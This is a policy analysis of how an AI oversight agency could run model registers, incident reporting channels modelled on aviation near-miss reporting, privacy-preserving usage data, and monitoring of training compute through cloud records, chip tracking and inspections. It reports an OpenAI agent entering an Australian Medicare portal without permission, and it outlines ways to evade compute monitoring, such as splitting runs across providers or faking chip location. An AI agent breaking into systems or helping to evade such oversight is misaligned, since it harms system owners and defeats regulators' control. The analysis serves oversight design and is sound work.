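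The 20% rule works badly for a model that is updated weekly. It requires the developer to compare each new version with the most capable one so far, so four successive increases of 19% would double the model's training compute (1.19^4 is about 2.0) without requiring a full entry. The twice-yearly check might reveal the change, but up to six months late. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would fix this.

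Changes outside the model are harder to catch. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 did not change its size, data or training compute. New York's reporting duty depends on whether a version is "substantially modified", and each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides that. An agency should write its own definition of the term and include major changes to a model's tools, memory and safeguards.

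### A register of cleared open-weight models

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a stricter register for foreign open-weight models, as part of a larger plan for an industry-funded regulator. The developers of these models may have no reason to obey American rules, so a government supervisor would test the models at public expense and list those that passed. American companies could deploy a foreign open-weight model only if it was listed, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned it to weaken safeguards or increase dangerous abilities. If a model failed, someone could submit a repaired version and pay for the retest.

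One public test of a model would save hundreds of companies from each testing it themselves. But testing ten models a year could cost more than CAISI's whole budget for 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' budget implies a cost per review that would bring the total to between $17 million and $39 million a year.

The declaration is the weakest part, because further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the company only wanted a better customer-service assistant. An honest company could unknowingly sign a false declaration. A short standard test after fine-tuning would be more reliable. Thomas concedes that a determined individual can always get a foreign model. He expects the rules to work mainly on businesses, which in his view account for most use and much of the risk.

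### Objections to a register

A small team could read every filing, which would avoid the most common complaint about registers, that nobody reads what is filed. If the register held 60 models, each checked twice a year, and developers added 40 full entries, officials would receive 160 filings a year. At two working days each, reading them would take 320 days, or about a year's work for one and a half people. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of three, a policy manager and two technical experts, which would have time left for follow-up questions. New York has arranged for the new AI centre at Binghamton University to help review companies' safety frameworks. The agency should also decide in advance what actions a filing can trigger, such as an early test when a developer reports a large jump in cyber ability.

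Critics also fear that registration will turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues say their register should contain no licensing requirement and isn't intended as a first step towards excessive regulation. But they list licences, compulsory off-switches and limits on access among the things a government could later build on it, so the fear is reasonable. In China, companies generally wait for the regulator to accept a generative AI filing before they launch, which gives the fear some support. Thomas's list is in effect a licensing scheme, because a model that fails the test stays off the market.

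A true register differs legally from a licence because officials cannot refuse a complete and honest filing. The filing takes effect when it arrives, even if they dislike the model. A law could say so explicitly and leave any power to block a release to a separate vote. A future legislature could still go further, but the agency could not block releases by delaying paperwork.

The objection about theft is harder to answer. Like a store of model weights, a single file on every frontier model would attract spies. In 2015, hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. McKernon and colleagues would leave out the location of data centres because of this risk, but they would still have developers describe how they protect their weights. That description might help a thief more than anything else in the register. The agency could instead record only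 the security level a developer claims, as in the Heron 3 entry, and let inspectors read the details on the developer's premises.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests passing confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then spot a problem, but thieves would also have more places to steal the reports from. It would be safer to share the basic entry widely and release test results only when another state explains why it needs them.

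Mulani and Whittlestone warn that developers who must report all their test results may choose not to run some tests. They suggest promising developers that officials will use the results only in certain ways, and perhaps giving them some protection from liability. Requiring developers to list the tests they did not run would also help, because the agency would then have a reason to run a missing test itself, such as one for biological weapons risks.

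## How would the agency learn of failures after release?

Tests and register entries mostly describe a model before the public uses it. After release, the agency depends on other people to tell it what goes wrong. It needs four separate channels, because people who report a disaster, a near miss or an employer's misconduct have different motives and fears. The table gives one workable design, though existing laws set different deadlines.

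| Channel | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What the agency does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident report | The developer | The agency's duty desk, and any organisation affected | First facts within 72 hours, details later | Orders the developer to keep its logs, warns others at risk, decides whether to investigate or retest |
| Confidential near-miss report | Engineers, testers, business users | A neutral body that cannot punish anyone | Within about ten days | Removes names, looks for patterns, sends out warnings |
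| Whistleblower report | Current and former staff, contractors | A legal team at the agency, or an attorney general | At any time | Protects the person, obtains documents, investigates the company |
| Routine data on use | The developer | The agency's analysts | Monthly | Compares failure rates between versions and over time |

### What companies must already report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of a "critical safety incident", given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same terms that New York later used in the RAISE Act. In the EU, the AI Act sets a basic duty to report incidents for developers of models with systemic risk. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

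| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
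| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
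| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | The same |

The American triggers are so high that an AI agent that did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would usually fall below them. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls the narrower coverage a mistake.

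Both state laws require every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but their fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a very powerful model would face no specified fine for failing to report.

The public will learn little from these reports, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. California may pass them to legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may omit anything a company calls a trade secret. The first anonymised summary from California's emergency office is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, and New York's equivalent is due a year later, according to the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. Neither law's reporting section specifies what officials should do with a report beyond reviewing it.

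A new federal agency could still build on these laws. Each state can accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. A company could then satisfy all three governments with one report, though it would still need to send New York a copy.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released. These are the main events in Australian time:

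- **19 June, 4–5 a.m.** (still 18 June in the United States): an internal agent with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models is researching medical spending. It gets into the portal without a password and opens non-public files.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
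- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check.
- **15 September:** they confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the same delays could have followed a much worse breach.

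OpenAI apparently did not know for 54 days what its agent had done. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this gap, because it starts to run only when a developer learns of an incident or has reason to suspect one. A duty to monitor would have helped, and OpenAI now supports one. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated. The company defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise confidential information. UK AISI took three days to notice its own agents' attacks in July. At that speed, OpenAI would have found the Medicare breach on 22 June.

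At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI told Australia. The company said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Neither New York's 72-hour deadline nor California's 15-day deadline would have applied, because the breach was far too small to trigger either state's law and New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Had they applied, the deadlines counted from 12 August would have been 15 August and 27 August respectively. The EU code's five-day rule for cyber breaches comes closest to applying, but OpenAI could have argued that this breach was not serious. The report would also have gone to Brussels, not to the people in Canberra who needed it.

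A duty to tell the victim is missing. A developer that has good reason to believe its model entered a system without permission should have to notify the system's owner, and an official contact in the owner's country, within 72 hours. OpenAI's point about checking the facts has some merit, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But developers can state in an early report what remains uncertain, and both state laws already let them amend reports.

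The last nine days of the delay occurred inside the Australian government. Almost 36 hours of that passed because of the inbox OpenAI chose, and a published emergency number for AI developers would have avoided this. The government was responsible for the rest. Officials rated the breach "low" in impact and wrote in their briefing for the minister that it had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute heard about it only after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told the institute. If every public body had been required to copy AI incident reports to the AI agency on the day it read them, the institute would have been brought in on 11 September.

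Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, and the cybersecurity chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The agency needs a fixed rule on when the public hears about an incident, since the company and the government that was hacked may both prefer to wait.

### How aviation collects near misses

Mandatory reports reach the agency after something serious has happened. The best-known system for catching problems earlier is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

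The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) explains that the crew told their company but had no way to warn other airlines.

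The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, launched a reporting programme in 1975. In April 1976 it brought in NASA, the space agency, to run it. Pilots had good reason to be wary of reporting their own mistakes to the FAA because, unlike NASA, it can fine them and suspend their licences. The FAA provides funding, but NASA pays for the director, which NASA (2017) says helps keep the system independent.

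NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Someone files it online or by post. The top strip of the form holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days and group it with any other reports of the same event.
3. If they see a hazard, they send a warning, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it.
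4. They choose some reports for closer study, and may phone the reporter to ask what happened.
5. NASA returns the strip as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It destroys the original report, and the anonymous version of each report chosen for study goes into a public database.

The reporter gets limited protection in return. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold. The violation must have been unintentional. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it. A separate regulation stops the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence, except for information about accidents and crimes.

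By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but the warning is often enough. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The published chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it, and the FAA arranged a correction.

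### What carries over to AI

AI developers and testers have the problem that the airlines had in 1974. Suppose a tester discovers that a supposedly sealed test network is open to the internet, and closes the connection before anything goes wrong. No law in the table requires the tester to report this, but every other organisation that tests agents could use the warning. A neutral recipient, expert readers and quick anonymous alerts would work for AI much as they do for aviation.

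Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 from a large workforce flying similar aircraft under common procedures, so removing a name and a flight number usually hides the reporter. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a report about an unusual fault in a large training run might identify the company, and perhaps the team. The agency would have to delay some alerts or describe only the general fault and its fix.

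The protection from penalties also needs a different design. Pilots fear losing their licence, which the FAA can promise not to take, but AI engineers have no licence and mainly fear their employer, so the law would have to stop companies from punishing engineers who report. Companies might also want immunity. They should get it only for near misses that they report quickly and did not cause deliberately, because a broader promise would let a company escape punishment for serious harm by reporting it.

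Destroying the originals would be a mistake in AI, because an agent's logs may be the only way to reconstruct what it did, and investigators may need them months later. The near-miss office could delete the reporter's name while the developer keeps the logs.

### The proposed AI incident hub

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes a national AI Incident Reporting Hub modelled partly on ASRS. Companies, researchers, campaign groups and members of the public could report to it voluntarily. It would cover actual harms, such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and hazards that could plausibly cause harm, such as a model's newly discovered ability to help make weapons.

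The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, so that reporting takes little effort and reveals few secrets. People could choose to share their names with only the hub's staff. The staff could follow up on credible threats and share them with other departments, while the public would see a less detailed version of the reports. Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their own report would get earlier or fuller access to the data. Existing databases, such as the OECD's, rely mainly on news stories, which Croxton and colleagues think capture a small fraction of incidents.

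They would put the hub in NIST because it works closely with companies and does not punish them. This argument has weakened since 2024. The Commerce Department, which contains NIST, also administers the export controls that blocked two Anthropic models in 2026. A company might reasonably fear that a confidential report to NIST would reach other parts of the department. The administration has also stopped NIST's AI centre from publishing its assessments, so the hub might be unable to issue the warnings that make reporting worthwhile. A body outside Commerce would be closer to the arrangement between NASA and the FAA.

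Croxton and colleagues estimate a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because they based it on the budgets of two other federal programmes and did not calculate how many analysts a given number of reports would require. Even the low figure equals the entire annual budget that Congress gives the federal AI testing centre.

A voluntary hub also depends on companies being willing to report, and they are likely to be least willing when an incident is most embarrassing. Croxton and colleagues answer that disclosure builds public trust and earns favour with regulators. Those benefits may be enough to get companies to report near misses, but the law still needs to require them to report serious incidents.

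### Reports from employees

An employee may know that a company has hidden an incident or ignored its own safety rules. This information needs a separate channel from reports of honest mistakes. Hooey stresses that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing system nor a means of enforcement. Engineers would report fewer mistakes if each report could start an investigation, but a whistleblower wants an investigation and needs the evidence preserved.

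SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company cannot use a contract to stop them from making these reports. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

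Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give those who do a monthly update on what the company has done in response. Directors and senior officers see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them.

The main weakness of SB 53's new protections is that they leave out some employees who could report failures. They would not cover, for example, a billing engineer who finds that someone deleted records of an attack. An older California law protects other employees who report violations, but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors who test models are also a likely source of reports, and a federal law should cover them explicitly.

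A public channel would also help where private evaluators are restricted in what they can publish. If Apollo is not free to publish an OpenAI employee's statement, the employee could take the warning directly to an agency with the power to demand records.

### Why the number of reports misleads

Once reports arrive, officials and journalists will want to count them. The count depends on three things:

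reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose people use a model 1,000,000 times in a month, it fails once in every 1,000 uses, and they report a tenth of the failures. The agency receives 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 100 reports. If a new law or a simpler form triples the share reported, the agency receives 300, although the model still fails 1,000 times. It would also receive 300 if use tripled instead, or if the model became three times as likely to fail. The model has become less reliable only in the last case.

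The count can also stay the same while a system gets worse. If the failure rate doubles while the share of failures reported halves, perhaps because users have stopped expecting a response, the agency still receives 100 reports.

Aviation shows how large these effects can be. Reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, without flying becoming 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with any statistic based only on the number of reports. Charlie Billings, whom Hooey quotes, thought the value lay in studying the reporters' accounts closely rather than counting events.

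To interpret a count of reports, the agency needs the number of uses, which developers already have, and the share of failures that are reported. It can estimate that share by checking a random sample of uses. If reviewers examine 20,000 of the million uses and find 20 failures, the failure rate is about 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.065% to 0.154%. That implies 650 to 1,540 failures in the month, so 100 reports would represent 6% to 15% of them. The estimate is rough, but it would be enough to detect a jump to 30% in the share reported.

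### What data on use could developers share?

A monthly return for Heron 3, the invented model in the register example, might contain:

- the number of conversations and agent sessions, by model version and broad type of use;
- how often agents tried to enter a system or use a password without permission, and how often the developer's monitoring stopped them;
- how many accounts the developer closed, and why;
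- how many requests its software flagged as dangerous, and how many of those a human reviewer confirmed;
- the results of the random sample.

The confirmed cases matter because automatic flags are misleading when real cases are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A developer that reported only its flags could look dangerous because its software was oversensitive, or safe because the software missed most cases.

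Privacy is the strongest objection to this channel. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and businesses paste in confidential documents. A government that receives information about those conversations, even for safety, could later want it for policing or immigration enforcement. Users who suspected this might stop asking for help they need.

The agency does not need the conversations, because the developer can do the counting on its own computers and send only totals, much as hospitals and insurers in the Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel network do for drug safety. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool for this kind of analysis. Clio uses an AI model to summarise conversations without personal details and group them by topic, and it drops groups that are too small. The agency could require every published or shared figure to cover at least,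 say, 1,000 users. The law should also ban any other use of the data, and allow inspectors to read individual records only on the developer's premises while investigating a particular incident.

These limits could hide serious misuse by small groups. If 40 people used a model to plan work on a dangerous pathogen, a minimum of 1,000 users would keep them out of the return, and the agency would have to learn of them from incident reports or on-site inspection. The agency would also rely on how the developer sorts conversations, so its staff should test the sorting software on invented examples and compare the results between companies.

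The agency would learn less about failures of open-weight models, because developers cannot see what people do with copies run on their own machines and have no data to share. The agency could ask companies that offer these models as an online service for similar totals, but for private copies it would have to rely on victims and users to report what went wrong.

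## Could the agency monitor the computing power behind AI?

A developer that ignored the law would not register, report incidents or send data on use, but it would still need chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks. Nvidia designs most of them, a small number of factories make them, and a few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own a large share. An agency can count chips and track their sale, which is much harder to do with data or research ideas.

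Laws also set compute thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

### What a run of 10^26 operations needs

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. In a large training run it might sustain 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 operations would then take

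10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. The table divides this among clusters of different sizes and assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days |

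A cluster of 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so the local power company will know about it. Its buildings and cooling equipment are also visible in satellite images. But a site with 10,000 chips could be mistaken for an ordinary data centre.

The larger cluster finishes sooner, though. An inspector who visited on one random day a year would have an 8% chance of arriving during the 29-day run and a 79% chance of arriving during the 290-day run. The agency would therefore need continuous records to know what a very large cluster was used for, even though the cluster itself is easy to find. An annual visit would probably fall during a run on a smaller cluster, if the agency could overcome the difficulty of finding it.

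Newer chips make detection harder. If a chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 of them would need only 116 days.

### Declarations and cloud records

The least intrusive tool is a declaration, in which a developer tells the agency how much compute it used or plans to use. This needs no new technology. A declaration doesn't prove that the figure is accurate, but it gives the agency a claim to check and a basis for punishing the developer if it lied.

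President Biden's revoked 2023 order also required companies to declare any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full theoretical speed. A cluster half that size would have escaped the rule and could still have completed a 10^26-operation run in 58 days. The limit would have to be about 8,000 chips to catch every cluster able to finish such a run within a year.

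In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using cloud companies as a second source. Many developers rent their chips from these companies, which already keep billing records. Under the proposal, a cloud company would verify the identity of any customer who wanted enough chips to train a frontier model and ask how they planned to use them. It would then compare the answer with its own records and report any mismatch to the government. It could also refuse to serve a customer who had not filed the required notices.

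Billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. Multiplying these by the chips' speed gives the most compute the customer could have used. Many providers also record power use, network traffic and how busy each chip is, which can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Providers normally cannot see the customer's code or data, so they could not tell whether a model was being trained on chemistry, for example.

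Heim and colleagues considered record-keeping highly feasible and thought providers could probably identify large training runs. In one academic test, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy using technical data about the chips. But Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might be too high when each mistake could lead a regulator to investigate an innocent customer. The test also used cleaner data than a commercial data centre would produce, and nobody was trying to evade detection. A customer could disguise a training run, though doing so would probably slow it down.

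Splitting a training run is a simpler way to cheat. A developer could train for ten days with each of three providers, carrying the half-finished model from one to the next. With 100,000 chips, each provider would see about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well below a limit of 10^26. The agency could catch this only if providers reported how fast each customer used compute as well as the total, and if it combined their reports. Shell companies could still hide who the customer was. And where a developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, the provider's report is just another declaration by the developer.

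Customer checks became more urgent in 2026. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the White House has asserted that China's Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips rented through cloud services in Thailand, which would not have required smuggling chips into China. A US Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters that could train advanced models. The rule serves export control, so a safety agency could not use it to learn what an American developer was training.

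### Checking where chips are

Regulators can check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the challenge must come from within 100 kilometres. Delays on the line can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. But someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by answering from another computer near the server. The method also cannot locate a chip that is switched off or offline.

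*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the available methods. CSET judges these timed checks, backed by physical inspections, to be the most robust and feasible option, but says their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It expects the checks mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

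Industry and lawmakers have disagreed about whether chip-tracking technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could do it, but he has nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the tracking bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips.

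Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the association's case. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software sends technical data from the customer's servers to an Nvidia cloud service, and on newer chips it can confirm that the hardware is genuine. It covers more than 100,000 chips, only as many as the largest cluster in the table. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties. The tool shows that tracking works with customers who cooperate, but a smuggler would remove the software.

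The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on advanced chips sent abroad. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Commerce Department could choose among timed checks, company statements and site inspections. The version a House committee approved in March gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

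Chip smuggling can be large enough to matter for AI training. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March the Justice Department accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 72 days.

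### Inspecting data centres

An inspector can establish how many chips are at a site, what type they are and how they are connected. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated such inspections as technically ready. They put location tracking built into chips and monitoring by the chips themselves in their lowest category of readiness. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so they have no obvious reason to understate how ready the tools for a halt are.

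Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If an operator has removed 1% of the chips from a site, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which would take eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But 1,000 chips from each of ten sites could together complete the run in 290 days, so the agency would have to add up small losses across the country.

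The timing of audits also matters. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects to the bill's "periodic" audits because a company that knows the date can move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and Commerce could address it by making visits random or giving very little notice.

A visit also shows little about what the chips did last month. Meters on the power supply could help, because training tends to draw more power, in large synchronised surges, while serving customers draws less and the load varies more smoothly. IFP says that early evidence suggests the two may be easy to tell apart when nobody is hiding anything, but that it is unclear whether the method would work against deliberate disguise.

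### Hardware that attests what it ran

With the most ambitious tool, the chips would keep a signed record of their work. The operator would declare each job, and the agency would compare the declarations with the chips' records. It could also re-run small samples in a secure facility to check that the declared program produces the recorded result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as showing that a data centre has too few unexplained chip-hours to break the rules.

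That standard is demanding. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^26 operations uses 7.9% of them. To rule out one hidden run of that size, the operator would have to account for more than 92% of its chip time. If the limit were 10^25 operations, it would have to account for more than 99%.

Re-running samples of the recorded work is easier than making sure that the record is complete and that each re-run would expose a false declaration. If false declarations covered 7.9% of the recorded work, 40 random samples would have a 96% chance of including at least one. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the agency would need to know how much difference to allow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes another gap. A chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, so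 an operator could declare a job as slow and inefficient and use the spare capacity for something else.

Chips can already attest to some properties of the code they run, but no developer could yet use this to prove to a regulator what a whole frontier training run contained. A cryptographic proof could in principle show which model produced an answer without revealing anything else, but IFP says such proofs still slow the computation unacceptably. Secure enclaves are already vulnerable to physical tampering, and the risk is greater here because the operator can work on the chips for months.

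### The Institute for Progress's plan

IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. Its 2026 plan responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. IFP wants the tools to exist in case governments agree to a slowdown, since the alternative might be a blunt shutdown of data centres. It does not argue that a slowdown is needed now.

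The plan has four main parts:

- **A consortium.** CAISI would lead it jointly with industry. It would decide which claims about computing need checking and by when, and pay technical teams to build the tools.
- **Shared testbeds.** Researchers would get AI hardware that they could open, alter and try to break. A single rack of current equipment can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.
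- **Prizes.** Small ones would reward solutions to defined problems, such as recognising training from power data. A larger contest would give each team a cluster of under one megawatt and a mock agreement, for example to run models but not train them. Teams would win money for cheating undetected or for proving that a rival had cheated.
- **A fully verifiable data centre.** A pilot would combine the best methods and show whether they work together at a reasonable cost, with intelligence agencies trying to defeat them.

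The contest is the best idea in the plan because it would show how the tools fail before anyone relied on them. IFP concedes that contestants could not match the best foreign intelligence services, but the mock agreements would still reveal which methods fail against a moderately skilled opponent, which nobody knows today.

Industry's role is a weakness in the plan. The test cluster alone could cost more than CAISI's 2026 budget, so the plan relies on donated hardware and philanthropy. Companies would help choose what to verify and also supply the equipment for testing it. IFP thinks their cooperation is essential, and it probably is for the engineering, but the government should decide which claims to check. IFP also admits that American involvement could make foreign governments trust the results less.

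The advanced hardware matters most between rival countries and less for a domestic agency. IFP itself says enforcement within the United States may be feasible without new technology, because the government can threaten legal action. The agency can subpoena a developer's records, question its engineers and compare its account with the cloud company's bills, which rival countries cannot do to each other. A national register of chip sales is the more useful proposal for domestic work, and it could also support a levy on compute.

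### Why chips are harder to track than nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a model for combining weak tools into a stronger system. Countries declare their nuclear material and sites. These declarations prove little on their own, so inspectors visit to check them by counting, weighing and measuring radiation. Because a visit reveals little about the weeks before it, inspectors also put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas to show whether anyone moved material between visits.

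The system missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, even though the IAEA had been regularly checking the country's declared material. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a wider range of places at short notice and take swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol applies only in countries that accept it.

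An AI agency could copy the combination of methods, but chips are harder to account for in several ways:

- Nuclear material emits radiation and leaves traces that inspectors can find after someone has moved it. A chip leaves none, and a training run sends out no signal that stations abroad could detect, as an underground nuclear test does.
- Making bomb material from natural uranium requires large, specialised plants. A chip that serves customers in the morning can train a forbidden model in the afternoon without any physical change.
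- A seal suits material in storage. Chips earn money only while they run, and technicians have to open the machines to replace failed parts.
- The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount hardly changes. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year.

Chips are easier to track than plutonium in some ways. Each can carry a unique secret key, and very few factories can make advanced ones. A register that starts at the factory would therefore be fairly complete for new chips, although millions are already in use. Undeclared sites would remain the main danger. IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for them with satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records, much as national intelligence agencies support the IAEA.

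### Will compute still matter?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in two years, which 1,000 chips could perform in 29 days. To keep covering that ability, an agency would have to lower its threshold a hundredfold, and would soon be monitoring universities and medium-sized companies. Developers can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its answers, which takes far less compute than developing them from scratch.

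Defenders reply that new abilities tend to appear first in the models that use the most compute, and the largest runs keep growing. Barnett and colleagues, citing forecasts from 2025, expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. An agency that watched the largest runs could learn about a new danger before it spread. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the leaders by about eight months, so the warning might give hospitals or software companies that long to prepare. This is a good argument for using compute as an early warning, but it does not show that an agency could use compute to stop an ability from spreading. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by anything like ten times a year, an agency could not do so for long.

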